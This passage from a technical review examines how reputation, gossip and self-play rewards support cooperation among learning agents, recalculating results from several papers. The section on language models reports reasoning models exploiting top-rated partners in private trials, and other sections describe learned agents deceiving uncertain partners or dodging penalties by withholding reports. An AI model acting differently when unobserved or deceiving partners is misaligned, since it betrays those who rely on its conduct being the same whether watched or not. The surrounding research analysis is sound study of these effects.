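Every agent has an opinion of every other agent, which is a number from −1 to 1. The opinion moves towards 1 when it sees the other agent behave well and towards −1 when it sees it behave badly. The agent then replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius, a form of averaging known as DeGroot opinion dynamics. A radius of zero keeps opinions private, and an infinite radius shares them with everyone. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it over recent updates, and the agent receives this number as an extra reward at each step.

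The first test is a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program randomly divides them into groups of five. The payoffs are those of a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, plus 1 added to each payoff. Observers always approve of cooperation, but disapprove of defection only if they cooperated themselves, so two defectors form no new opinion of each other.

These agents consistently defected without reputations but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with them. At this ratio and without an extra reward, an agent does better by cooperating only if more than half of its partners act on labels.

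With the extra reward, cooperation is the better choice even if no agent ever looks at a partner's reputation. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 per round, whatever the others do. But an agent that always cooperates ends up with a reputation near 1, and one that always exploits cooperators ends up near −1. Among cooperators, the first therefore receives a total reward of 2 + 1 = 3 per round and the second 3 − 1 = 2 (own calculation). The experiment shows that agents learn to cooperate for a good rating when the rating is itself a reward, but it is weak evidence that they would cooperate because partners respond to gossip.

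The broadcast radius made little difference in this game. Wu and Silva suggest that agents meet so many others directly that they learn little from gossip. None of the reported runs kept opinions private, so there is no comparison with a game without gossip.

The second test, a version of Harvest with 10 agents, includes that comparison. Observers disapprove when an agent takes one of the last two apples in view, and approve when it stands next to such an apple and leaves it. If an observer sees no apples, it disapproves of every agent in sight. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. Observers disapprove of firing it at an agent with a good reputation, but firing at one with a bad reputation carries no penalty.

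Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 for ordinary learners, which stripped the field early. A larger radius increased the harvest and spread it more evenly over time. It also meant that a larger share of the punishing shots hit agents with bad reputations. But when everyone shared opinions with everyone, earnings became less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target wherever it went and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefits without this inequality.

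Even the version with private opinions is not fully decentralised. The reward still uses the average opinion of the whole population, so some central process has to collect those opinions during training. The agents also always report their opinions truthfully. An agent that could lie might disparage a competitor or hide its own bad conduct, but Wu and Silva leave dishonest reporting for future work.

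*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) combines gossip with learned judgements. Agents update their assessments after hearing from their neighbours, then use them to choose actions. A term in the training objective pulls each agent's assessments towards its neighbours' average, and LR2 has a similar term. Agreement makes gossip more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because agents that give everyone the same rating agree perfectly without showing who cooperates.

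### Language models that read scores

A language model can use a reputation without any training in the game, because it can read a description of the score. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models cooperate more with well-rated strangers. They used two instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12B-it) and three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think), which write out a chain of thought before answering.

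Each trial was a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt included the opponent's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history consistent with that score under image scoring. The model was told in half the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

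| Measure | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring opponents over low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation when no score was given | 60% | 20% |

Both groups responded to reputation, the reasoning models more strongly. The payoffs of a single round can't explain this, because defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, and the gain is larger against a likely cooperator (2) than against a likely defector (1; own calculation). The models may be following a pattern from human text, in which people treat those with good reputations better. In private trials, though, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with the top score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as exploiting the most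 trustworthy partners when unobserved.

This test measures what the models already do and gives little evidence about whether their cooperation would last. The scores were fixed in advance, no later partner reacted to a model's choice, and the models read ratings but never assigned them. The models are also small, so larger and newer ones may behave differently.

A further experiment suggests that the reasoning models often consider only the current round. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama. The paper's conclusion calls this a reminder about future reputations, but the reminder mentions only the total score, and these were repeated games with the same partner. Whether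 the reminder would also make the models protect their reputations among strangers is untested.

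## Reputation and self-play reward when agents are unsure which game they are in

The agents described so far could mostly take the rules of their game for granted, but an agent may also be unsure whether it would gain from cooperating. In a public goods game, contributing may be wasteful, exploitable or profitable, depending on the multiplication factor f. Orzan and colleagues use the term "environmental uncertainty" for uncertainty about the environment's rewards, to distinguish it from uncertainty about what other agents will do. Their 2024 experiments tested whether reputation and self-play reward still help when agents can observe f only approximately.

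### How the experiment works

Ten DQN agents each hold 4 coins. In each of 10,000 training epochs, the program picks two of them at random and draws a value of f between 0.5 and 3.5. The pair plays 200 rounds at that value, and then both agents update their networks. As before, a contribution benefits the pair as a whole when f is above 1, but benefits the contributor only when f is above 2.

Before each choice, an agent gets a reading of f with normally distributed random error added. The error has a standard deviation of 2, which is large given that f's range is only 3 units wide. The program replaces negative readings with 0. At f = 1.5, an agent reads a value below 1 in 40% of rounds and a value above 2 in another 40%, so four readings in five fall in the range of a different kind of game (own calculation).

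Reputation follows stern judging, except that the program updates labels only when the true f is at least 1. When f is below 1, nobody should contribute, so it would make no sense to penalise an agent for keeping its coins. The program assigns a wrong label about one time in a thousand. An agent sees its own reading and its partner's label, but not its own label.

The self-play reward makes up 90% of what the agent learns from. The agent doesn't know the true f, so it calculates the imagined payoff from its reading of f. An agent that reads 6 imagines earning 24 coins from contributing alongside its copy, even if the true value is 0.5 and each would actually earn 2.

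Some runs also include steering agents. They get noisy readings too, and contribute if the partner has label 1 and their own reading is at least 1.

### What noise did to the learners

The table gives the percentage of choices that were contributions, averaged over the last 50 epochs and 20 runs. None of these populations included steering agents.

| Condition | f = 0.5 | f = 1.0 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
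|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 2 | 78 | 98 |
| Noise | 9 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Noise and reputation | 22 | 25 | 33 | 65 |
| Noise and self-play reward | 31 | 36 | 45 | 78 |
| Noise and both | 30 | 37 | 49 | 83 |

Noise sharply reduced cooperation in the two games where cooperating benefits the pair. At f = 3.5, where even a selfish agent should contribute, the cooperation rate fell from 98% to 40%. Reputation and self-play reward each recovered much of this loss, and combining them recovered the most.

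The self-play reward helped only when there was noise. Without noise, it made no difference to DQN agents, while reputation raised cooperation at f = 1.5 and left the other games unchanged. Orzan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that agents sometimes get a high reading in a game with a low f, and the self-play reward is calculated as if that reading were correct. Cutting off negative readings also raises the average reading. At f = 0.5, the average after the cut is about 1.07, just high enough for mutual contribution to look worthwhile (own calculation).

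Both mechanisms also raised cooperation in games where it doesn't help. At f = 0.5, where each contribution leaves the pair worse off, agents with the self-play reward contributed more than three times as often as agents that had noisy readings but neither mechanism. These results need a benchmark, because even a perfect learner would make many mistakes with readings this poor.

### What the readings allow

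A selfish agent should contribute when it expects f to be above 2. The training values are spread evenly around 2, so a reading above 2 means that the expected f is also above 2. A selfish agent making the best use of its readings should therefore contribute whenever it reads more than 2. A more cooperative agent might contribute whenever it reads more than 1, the point above which the pair gains. These rules would give the following percentages (own calculation):

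| Rule | f = 0.5 | f = 1.0 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute if the reading is above 2 | 23 | 31 | 40 | 77 |
| Contribute if the reading is above 1 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 89 |

Agents with noise alone contributed much less often than they would have under the selfish rule. Their rates match those of an agent that contributes only when its reading of f is above a threshold somewhere between 3.2 and 4 (own calculation). At f = 3.5, unreliable readings account for a drop in the contribution rate from 98% to 77%, and a failure to learn accounts for the further drop to 40%. The agents could have earned more reward by contributing more often, even without caring about anyone else.

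With the self-play reward, the agents' rates were close to those of the selfish rule, only 1 to 8 percentage points higher. If each agent's imagined action were the one it had just taken, the reward would make contributing worthwhile at readings above about 1, and the rates should have been close to those in the second row (own calculation). Much of the apparent gain in cooperation may therefore come from better learning, rather than from agents becoming much more willing to make sacrifices for the pair.

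The benchmark also implies that noise should raise a selfish agent's contribution rate at f = 1.5 from zero to 40%, because the agent often has good reason to think that f is higher. Noise reduced cooperation in the experiment because the DQN agents cooperated 78% of the time without it, far more than self-interest explains. The tabular Q-learners in the same study defected at f = 1.5 when they knew f, so noise could hardly have lowered their cooperation.

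### Wasted contributions and useful ones

Each contribution changes the pair's total by 4(f − 1) coins. The pair loses 2 coins at f = 0.5, breaks even at f = 1.0, and gains 2 at f = 1.5 and 10 at f = 3.5. One contribution at f = 3.5 therefore offsets the losses from five at f = 0.5. The next table shows the average gain per player per round compared with a pair that never contributes (own calculation).

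| Condition or rule | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 | Average of the four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.00 | 1.56 | 9.80 | 2.84 |
| Noise | −0.18 | 0.32 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| Noise and reputation | −0.44 | 0.66 | 6.50 | 1.68 |
| Noise and self-play reward | −0.62 | 0.90 | 7.80 | 2.02 |
| Noise and both | −0.60 | 0.98 | 8.30 | 2.17 |
| Contribute if the reading is above 2 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 7.73 | 2.02 |
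| Contribute if the reading is above 1 | −0.80 | 1.20 | 8.94 | 2.33 |
| Always contribute | −2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 |

Both mechanisms were clearly worth having for the group in this mix of games, because the extra waste was small compared with the gains. Adding the self-play reward cost each player 0.44 coins per round at f = 0.5 and earned each player 3.80 at f = 3.5. Adding reputation cost 0.26 and earned 2.50.

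Always contributing would have earned even more. An agent that gets the lowest possible reading, 0, should still expect f to be about 1.5, because most of the training range lies above 1. A group that wanted the highest total should therefore ignore its readings and contribute every time. Over the whole training range, this would earn 4.00 coins per player per round more than never contributing, and perfect knowledge of f would raise the gain only to 4.17 (own calculation). So most of the loss comes from agents that are unwilling to contribute or haven't learned when it pays, rather than from uncertainty about the game.

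This result depends on the mix of games. If competitive games at f = 0.5 outnumbered cooperative ones at f = 3.5 by more than five to one, a group that always contributed would do worse than one that never did, and the optimism that the mechanisms add would hurt the agents. The experiments used only one mix of games and one level of noise, so they don't show how the mechanisms would adapt to others.

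### Adding steering agents

Each cell in the next table gives the cooperation rate with reputation alone, then the rate with reputation and self-play reward. All these runs have noise.

| Steering agents | f = 0.5 | f = 1.0 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 / 30 | 25 / 37 | 33 / 49 | 65 / 83 |
| 30% | 29 / 23 | 38 / 35 | 41 / 59 | 55 / 89 |
| 50% | 34 / 15 | 57 / 33 | 64 / 71 | 83 / 91 |
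| 70% | 37 / 13 | 70 / 46 | 76 / 77 | 87 / 89 |
| 90% | 45 / 13 | 98 / 62 | 98 / 81 | 100 / 91 |

With reputation alone, adding steering agents generally increased cooperation, even in the game where contributions are wasted. The exception was f = 3.5, where making 30% of the population steering agents lowered cooperation from 65% to 55%. Orzan and colleagues attribute the increase to optimistic readings, since noise can push a reading far above 1 but never below 0.

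With both mechanisms, replacing half the population with steering agents lowered cooperation from 30% to 15% at f = 0.5 and raised it from 49% to 71% at f = 1.5. This is the best result in the study because the learners contributed more where it helped and less where it didn't.

The paper's explanation for the lower waste is unconvincing. It suggests that learners pay less attention to steering agents when only 10% of their reward comes from the real game. This would weaken their tendency to cooperate in the mixed-motive and cooperative games, and the weaker tendency would carry over to the competitive one. But up to a steering share of 70%, learners with the self-play reward contributed more at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5 than those without it, so there was no weaker tendency to carry over.

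The last row also differs from the others because, with 90% steering agents, a population of ten has only one learner. It shows how a learner responds to an established system, but not whether learners can build one together. With both mechanisms, the results in this row varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 37 percentage points.

The paper is inconsistent about f = 1.0. Its conclusion states that reputation did not significantly affect behaviour there, but its results section reports a significant difference. The figures support the results section. Reputation alone raised cooperation at f = 1.0 from 12% to 25%. If each average comes from 20 runs, this increase easily passes the paper's significance threshold of 0.0001, and so does the increase from 9% to 22% at f = 0.5 (own calculation), which the results section counts as not significant. Reputation therefore appears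 to have raised cooperation in all four games.

Extra cooperation at f = 1.0 doesn't change the group's total, because a contributor loses 2 coins and its partner gains 2. But an agent that cooperates while its partner keeps defecting loses coins. The extra cooperation also shows that the learners could not limit their cooperation to the games where it is beneficial.

### Misreadings damage reputations

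Noise also makes labels less reliable. Suppose two steering agents play each other at f = 1.5. In 40% of rounds, an agent misreads f as below 1 and defects. If its partner had a good label, stern judging gives the defector a bad one, just as it would for deliberate exploitation, and the partner refuses to contribute in the next round.

If p is the chance of a reading above 1, two steering agents contribute at a long-run rate of p/(2 − p), which is 33% at f = 1.0, 43% at f = 1.5 and 81% at f = 3.5. If the same agents ignored labels and acted only on their readings, they would contribute 50%, 60% and 89% of the time (own calculation). Reputation therefore lowers cooperation among agents that already want to cooperate, because they are punished for misreadings that already reduce cooperation. It can still help selfish learners by giving them a reason to contribute.

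A rule that took an agent's reading into account could excuse such mistakes, but agents would then have an incentive to claim low readings. The experiments don't include a rule like this.

### What labels reveal about the game

Whether the program updates labels depends on the true f, which the agents never see. Labels may therefore carry information about the game as well as the partner.

Comparing cooperation rates between games can show whether the learners used more than their readings. The games at f = 0.5 and f = 1.0 produce such similar readings that no rule based on the reading alone can make cooperation rates differ by more than about 10 percentage points. Between f = 0.5 and f = 3.5, the limit is about 55 points (own calculation). All the noisy results without steering agents stay within these limits. With reputation and 90% steering agents, however, cooperation was 45% at f = 0.5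 and 98% at f = 1.0, a difference of 53 points. With both mechanisms and 50% steering agents, the rates at f = 0.5 and f = 3.5 differed by 76 points.

The partner's label is the only other thing a learner sees, so it is the likely source of the extra information. It could help in two ways. First, the mix of good and bad labels may differ between games, because the label dates from an earlier game when f is below 1 and reflects the previous round otherwise. The label can also act as a second reading of f. If a learner has a good label and its partner is a steering agent, the partner's new label is good only if the partner read a value of at least 1 in the previous round, which happens in 50% of rounds at f = 1.0 and 89% at f = 3.5.

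But labels alone can't explain the 98% contribution rate. This must be the learner's rate, because steering agents that follow the published rule contribute in at most half of the rounds at f = 1.0. They also keep losing their good labels through misreadings. A learner that contributes 98% of the time would see a partner with a bad label in about a third of rounds, so it must be contributing to partners with either label. The readings at f = 0.5 are almost the same, so the learner should contribute at least 84% of the time there too, whatever labels it sees (own calculation), but the reported rate is 45%.

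The program probably differed from its description. The learners may have trained on noisy readings but received exact ones during evaluation, which would let them tell the games apart directly. Comparing them with the selfish rule would then be less meaningful, because the calculation for that rule assumes noisy readings throughout. The results without steering agents show no sign of this, but the results with many steering agents are weak evidence about reputation under noise until someone checks the code.

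Even if the labels did reveal the game, the advantage would be hard to reproduce in practice. Suspending the rule at the right time requires knowing whether the agents' interests are aligned, and anyone who knows this could tell the agents directly. A fairer test would give the program that assigns labels its own noisy reading of the game.

The agents are also uncertain partly because they lack memory. As the paper describes it, an agent gets a new reading every round, while f stays the same for 200 rounds. The average of 16 readings would have a standard error of 0.5, and the average of all 200 an error of about 0.14 (own calculation). Negative readings are cut to 0, which shifts the averages, but the averages would still differ clearly between the four games. An agent that remembered its readings could soon work out which game it was in. The study doesn't compare the simple remedy of adding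 memory with reputation or self-play reward.

### Two hundred rounds with one partner

In the 2021 experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, tabular Q-learners hardly cooperated under stern judging at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 unless the population included some steering agents. In the 2024 study, tabular Q-learners that knew f exactly quickly reached stable cooperation without steering agents at f = 1.5, even though the ratio there is only 3.

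Orzan and colleagues point to the smaller difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection in their game. At f = 1.5 the difference is 2 coins, twice the net cost of contributing, which is 1 coin. In the 2021 game it was four times the cost. But a smaller gain from mutual cooperation should make cooperation harder to learn. The 2021 learners cooperated more when the ratio of gain to cost was higher, and with random partners, a lower ratio means more of them must act on labels.

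The way agents meet is a better candidate. The 2021 agents met a randomly chosen partner in each encounter, while the 2024 agents stayed with one partner for 200 rounds. When f is at least 1, only the first round's label comes from play with an earlier partner. In the other 199 rounds, the label records what the partner did to this agent in the previous round. Once two agents meet, reputation therefore works much like direct reciprocity, even though the 2024 paper describes encounters as infrequent and any given pair meets in only one epoch out of 45 on average.

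Suppose both agents follow action rule 5, which contributes only to partners labelled 1, and agent A defects once by accident at f = 1.5 (own calculation):

| Round | Labels of A, B before the round | A, B play | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | D, C | 7, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | C, D | 3, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | C, C | 6, 6 |

A gains 1 coin in the first round and loses 3 in the second. B keeps its good label when it retaliates, so the two agents go back to cooperating in the third round. As with tit-for-tat, defecting lowers an agent's total discounted reward at the learners' discount factor of 0.99. Only the current partner has to act on labels for this to hold here, whereas with random partners at least four of an agent's nine possible partners would have to.

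Learners can also cooperate with a fixed partner without reputations. Geng and colleagues found that independent Q-learners that remember the previous round reliably learn the Pavlov policy described earlier. Plain tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome of learning, because an agent that cares enough about the future does best against a tit-for-tat partner by always cooperating, so it stops retaliating. Stern judging discourages this unconditional cooperation by giving a bad label to an agent that helps a badly labelled partner.

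The learners in the 2024 study had no memory, but the partner's label gave them a partial record of the last round. They couldn't see their own label, so the ordinary update could not link a contribution to the good treatment that followed. Long meetings may have made up for this. The tabular learners explored in 1% of rounds and changed their policies only after all 200 rounds. With two actions, only about one choice per meeting departed from the policy. An agent that always contributed to a partner following rule 5 earned 6 coins per round, while one that always defected earned 7 once and then 4. Each estimate therefore mostly reflected the result of using an action consistently, which favours contributing (own calculation).

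Other explanations remain possible. The 2021 learners explored ten times as often, which would have disrupted cooperation and given them more chances to profit from an occasional defection. Low exploration can also sustain cooperation through the lag between estimates described earlier, which Geng and colleagues regard as a false equilibrium. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same tabular learners defected at f = 1.5 when they had no labels. Extra training is probably not the cause either, since agents in both studies had about 400,000 encounters each, and the 2024 agents spent only about a quarter of theirs at f = 1.5 (own calculation).

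Chiva Gil's learners cooperated under stern judging without long meetings, but they could see their own labels. Something else must explain why the 2024 agents succeeded, because they could not see theirs.

Repeated meetings therefore seem the most likely explanation, but nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could draw new pairs after every round and leave everything else unchanged. If cooperation disappeared, the 2024 result would be a case of direct reciprocity that uses labels as memory. An experimenter could also assign random labels at the start of each meeting. If cooperation survived, the agents would not need information about how their partner had treated others. The same doubt applies to the DQN results with noise, because those agents also stayed with one partner for 200 rounds.

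### Related experiments

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same research group, though it tests neither reputation nor self-play reward. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, by Orzan, Acar and colleagues, reports experiments in which 20 DQN agents played in groups of four for 10 rounds at a time. The agents saw f with the same amount of noise and also saw what the others had done in the previous round. The study is mainly about attitudes to risk, but it includes risk-neutral agents, like those in the experiments above.

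Among these agents, noise increased cooperation in the competitive and mixed-motive games. The paper describes this kind of effect as consistent with earlier findings, but in the two-player study cooperation at f = 1.5 fell from 78% to 16%. The four-player result fits the selfish benchmark. In a group of four, a selfish agent should contribute only when it expects f to be above 4. With exact readings, it would never contribute at f = 1.5 or f = 3.5, but with noisy readings it would contribute about 7% and 32% of the time, respectively (own calculation).

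*Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, by Grossi, Orzan and colleagues, reports the same result in a third set-up, with two agents trained on single-round games using REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Across 80 runs, noise increased cooperation in the mixed-motive game and reduced it where cooperation was already the best choice for a selfish agent. Selfish agents should respond to noise this way, because misreadings push them away from their best action in every game. The fall at f = 1.5 in the 2024 study is therefore probably due to its unusually cooperative DQN agents rather than a general effect of noise.

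The group's publications describe the effect differently. The extended public goods game and the noisy readings come from *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), which reports that uncertainty makes the outcome less cooperative. That study divided each reward by the largest amount an agent could earn in that game, so mistakes in cooperative games count for less. A selfish agent that wrongly defects at f = 3.5 loses 3 coins out of a possible 14, while one that wrongly contributes at f = 0.5 loses 3 out of a possible 5 (own calculation). An agent unsure of f would then have more reason to defect. The 2024 paper doesn't mention this adjustment.

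Studies of people also disagree. In their 2023 paper, Orzan and colleagues cite several experiments in which uncertainty about payoffs significantly reduced contributions. In *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?*, people contributed about as much when they didn't know the rate of return as when it was fixed in advance, and their contributions declined similarly over time. The study suggests that the effect of uncertainty depends on its source.

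Agents could also deal with their uncertainty by telling each other what they know. The 2023 study let agents send messages that carried no penalty and had no preset meaning. When all the agents were equally unsure of f, messages increased cooperation. When only some were unsure, the informed agents learned to use messages to deceive and exploit them. *Learning in public goods games* (2025), the journal version, reports the same results. Grossi and colleagues add that an uncertain agent could better resist deception by keeping a statistical model of the values it had observed, but still didn't recover enough information about the game.

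These results matter for reputation because the program that assigns labels in the 2024 study also has access to the true f. That program always follows its rule. If agents that knew f assigned the labels themselves, they could mislead uncertain partners in the same way, for example by giving bad labels to agents that sensibly refused to contribute in a competitive game.

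## Wrong labels, changing payoffs and attitudes to risk

In the experiments with stern judging, every agent saw the same label for a given partner, even when that label was wrong. But agents that keep their own records can disagree. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that agents may see different encounters, or one of them may misread an encounter that both saw. Small mistakes of this kind are enough to make stern judging useless, even if no agent lies.

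### How private mistakes spread

Let +1 stand for a good label and for cooperating, and −1 for a bad label and for defecting. Under stern judging, an agent's new label is its action multiplied by its partner's label. Cooperating with a good partner (1 × 1) and defecting against a bad one (−1 × −1) both give +1, a good label.

Suppose two observers watch the same agent act. Each uses its own label for the agent's partner, and each misreads the action with probability ε, independently of the other. If both read the action correctly, they give the agent the same label only if they already agree about its partner. If just one misreads it, they give the same label only if they disagree about the partner. The action itself makes no difference to whether they agree. Let d be the share of agents about which the two observers disagree. Once every agent has acted again, the new share d′ is given by

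1 − 2d′ = (1 − 2ε)² (1 − 2d)

For any positive ε below one half, the factor (1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero with each round and d moves towards one half. With an error rate of 5%, observers that start in full agreement disagree on 10% of agents after one round, 33% after five and 44% after ten. With an error rate of one in a thousand, as in the learning experiments, they disagree on 43% of agents after 500 rounds (own calculation).

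By then the labels carry almost no information, because an observer considers about half of agents good whether they always cooperate, always defect or cooperate only with partners labelled good (action rule 5). In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, agents in a population following rule 5 would then earn 2 per encounter on average, while a lone defector would earn 2.5 (own calculation).

Public labels don't have this problem. Everyone, including the acting agent, uses the same label for the partner, so an agent following rule 5 gets a bad label only when the central program makes a mistake. The agent's next encounter replaces that label.

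Disagreement also spreads less under simple standing, because all cooperation counts as good under this rule, so observers can agree about a cooperator even if they disagree about its partner. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* argues that, when labels are private, good agents must be able to keep their good label after helping a bad partner. Only half of the leading eight combinations allow this.

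### The leading eight with private labels

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 players in which each player kept its own labels. Each player outside an encounter had a 90% chance of seeing it, and anyone who learned of an action misread it 5% of the time. Each of the leading eight strategies had its own simulation, in which it competed with both unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Players tended to copy those that earned more. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5. The table shows how often players used each strategy over the course of evolution.

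| Leading-eight strategy | This strategy | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% | 4.3% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 70.1% | 5.5% |
| L8, judging | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

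In a separate test with fixed strategies, stern judging labeled 50% of unconditional defectors good, as the derivation predicts. Simple standing labeled 31% of them good. Both rules give a bad player a good label for defecting against another bad player, so defectors are labeled good more often as they become more common. This explains why simple standing failed even though it limits disagreement about cooperators.

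Consistent standing did best. Like stern judging, it approves of only one action in each situation, but two bad players must cooperate to regain their good labels. A good player who helps a bad one also loses the good label. The forgiveness that *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* calls crucial therefore isn't necessary in every model. Even when consistent standing was common, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. The 50% for L8 involves no cooperation, because its followers come to regard everyone as bad and always defect.

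### Finer scores and shared verdicts

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* notes that private, noisy labels can split a population into groups with little or no cooperation between them. It proposes replacing the two labels with more finely graded opinions.

Suppose an observer scores an agent from 0 to 4, adding 1 for each good action and subtracting 1 for each bad one, and treats it as good if the score is at least 2. If the agent always behaves well and the observer misreads 5% of its actions, a two-valued label is wrong 5% of the time, but the score is below 2 after only about one in 6,900 encounters (own calculation). However, an agent with a score of 4 can exploit two good partners and lose its good standing only after a third defection.

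Another approach is to bring agents' opinions closer together. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, start from the large gap between models with public labels, where cooperation evolves easily, and models with private labels. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls public labels a strong idealisation, but notes that one framework can cover both kinds of model.

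The derivation above extends to cases in between. Suppose that after a share s of encounters, one observer announces its verdict and everyone adopts it, while after the rest each observer judges alone. These are the long-run results under stern judging with 5% errors, b = 5 and c = 1, when nearly everyone follows rule 5 (own calculation):

| Share of verdicts announced | Disagreement between observers | Cooperation | Payoff, rule 5 | Payoff, always defect |
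|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 39% | 60% | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| 10% | 32% | 67% | 2.66 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 8% | 88% | 3.51 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 3.80 | 0.48 |

If agents announce about 3% of their verdicts, that is enough to make defecting no better than following rule 5, but cooperation is then only 56%. For higher cooperation, agents must announce many more of their verdicts.

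These studies of private labels concern evolving strategies, and researchers disagree about what counts as a fair test. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), some earlier successes depended on allowing only small mutations, so free-riders could never directly invade a fully cooperative population. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) analysed whether each of the eight norms could resist both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. They found that particular features of the norms explained high cooperation and resistance to invasion.

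Lin and colleagues distinguish whether a rule resists invasion from whether an agent can learn the best response to it. In a population of private stern judges, a capable learner should end up defecting, because its actions no longer affect its labels. Most of the learning experiments described earlier avoid this problem by using public labels. LR2 and the gossip experiments let learners hold or assign their own ratings, but both push those ratings towards agreement.

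### When rewards change size

Payoffs can change during training too, for example because prices rise or a designer rescales the reward. An incentive of fixed size may then become too small. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an incentive of 2 exceeds the cost of cooperating. If every payoff triples, the cost rises to 3 and the same incentive no longer covers it. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the difference between cooperating and defecting unchanged.

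Altmann and colleagues prove this for MATE, the fixed-token scheme mentioned earlier. Let x be the token's value, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does, if

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

Their prisoner's dilemma has T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so the token must be worth at least 1, which is exactly the value they gave it. Any increase in the size of the rewards therefore breaks the condition. Until the rewards triple, cooperating is still the best reply to a cooperator but not to a defector. Beyond that, defecting is better against both (own calculation).

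In DRIVE, agents exchange the difference between their rewards, so the amount exchanged grows with the payoffs. If the donation game's payoffs triple, the gap between an exploiter and its victim grows from 4 to 12, so the exchange still swaps their rewards. When an agent has several neighbours, the one it leaves worst off determines its penalty, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the group grows.

The researchers compared the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of 10 episodes each. With constant rewards, MATE and DRIVE cooperated about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The table summarises the results when rewards changed. Its scales were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

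| Change in rewards | Scale during training | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 to 5 | Little change | Less cooperation, except in Harvest |
| Exponential decay | 1 to 0.02 | Little change | Less cooperation |
| Growth in steps | 10 to 13 | Little change | Less cooperation |
| Shrinking oscillation | Between 1 and 0 | Brief dips, then recovery | Dips without recovery |

DRIVE's dips occur when the scale falls close to zero, around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927 (own calculation). At those points, the agents have almost nothing to gain or lose from any action.

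The condition on x explains why MATE does worse when rewards grow, but not why it does worse when they shrink, since a token of 1 is then more than large enough. In that case, the tokens may have outweighed the rewards from the game, so that agents learned to collect tokens instead.

The comparison is also unfair to inequity aversion. An agent with guilt weight β values defecting against a cooperator at T − β(T − S). In this prisoner's dilemma, β must exceed one third to make cooperating better, however much the rewards grow or shrink (own calculation). Altmann and colleagues used 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had found for a different game in which agents compared running totals. The method's failure in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how it copes with changing rewards.

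Of the intrinsic rewards described earlier, prosocial weights and self-play shares are proportions of the payoffs, so rescaling the payoffs doesn't change which action they favour. In the gossip experiment, however, the reward for reputation always lies between −1 and 1. If the payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma tripled, cooperating would lower an agent's payoff by 3 per round, while going from the worst reputation to the best would still add only 2 to the reward (own calculation). LR2 multiplies payoffs by reputation, so it can withstand rescaling.

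DRIVE's guarantee applies only when every agent's rewards change in the same way, so it does not cover a worn sensor on one agent. A defector can also escape its penalty by not reporting its reward. The paper argues that this brings no stable advantage, because the agent also gives up any gains from the exchange. But an agent could report its reward only when it is lower than its neighbours'. The appendix acknowledges that no scheme based on self-reports can punish agents that always defect and never report.

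### Recovering from a disruption

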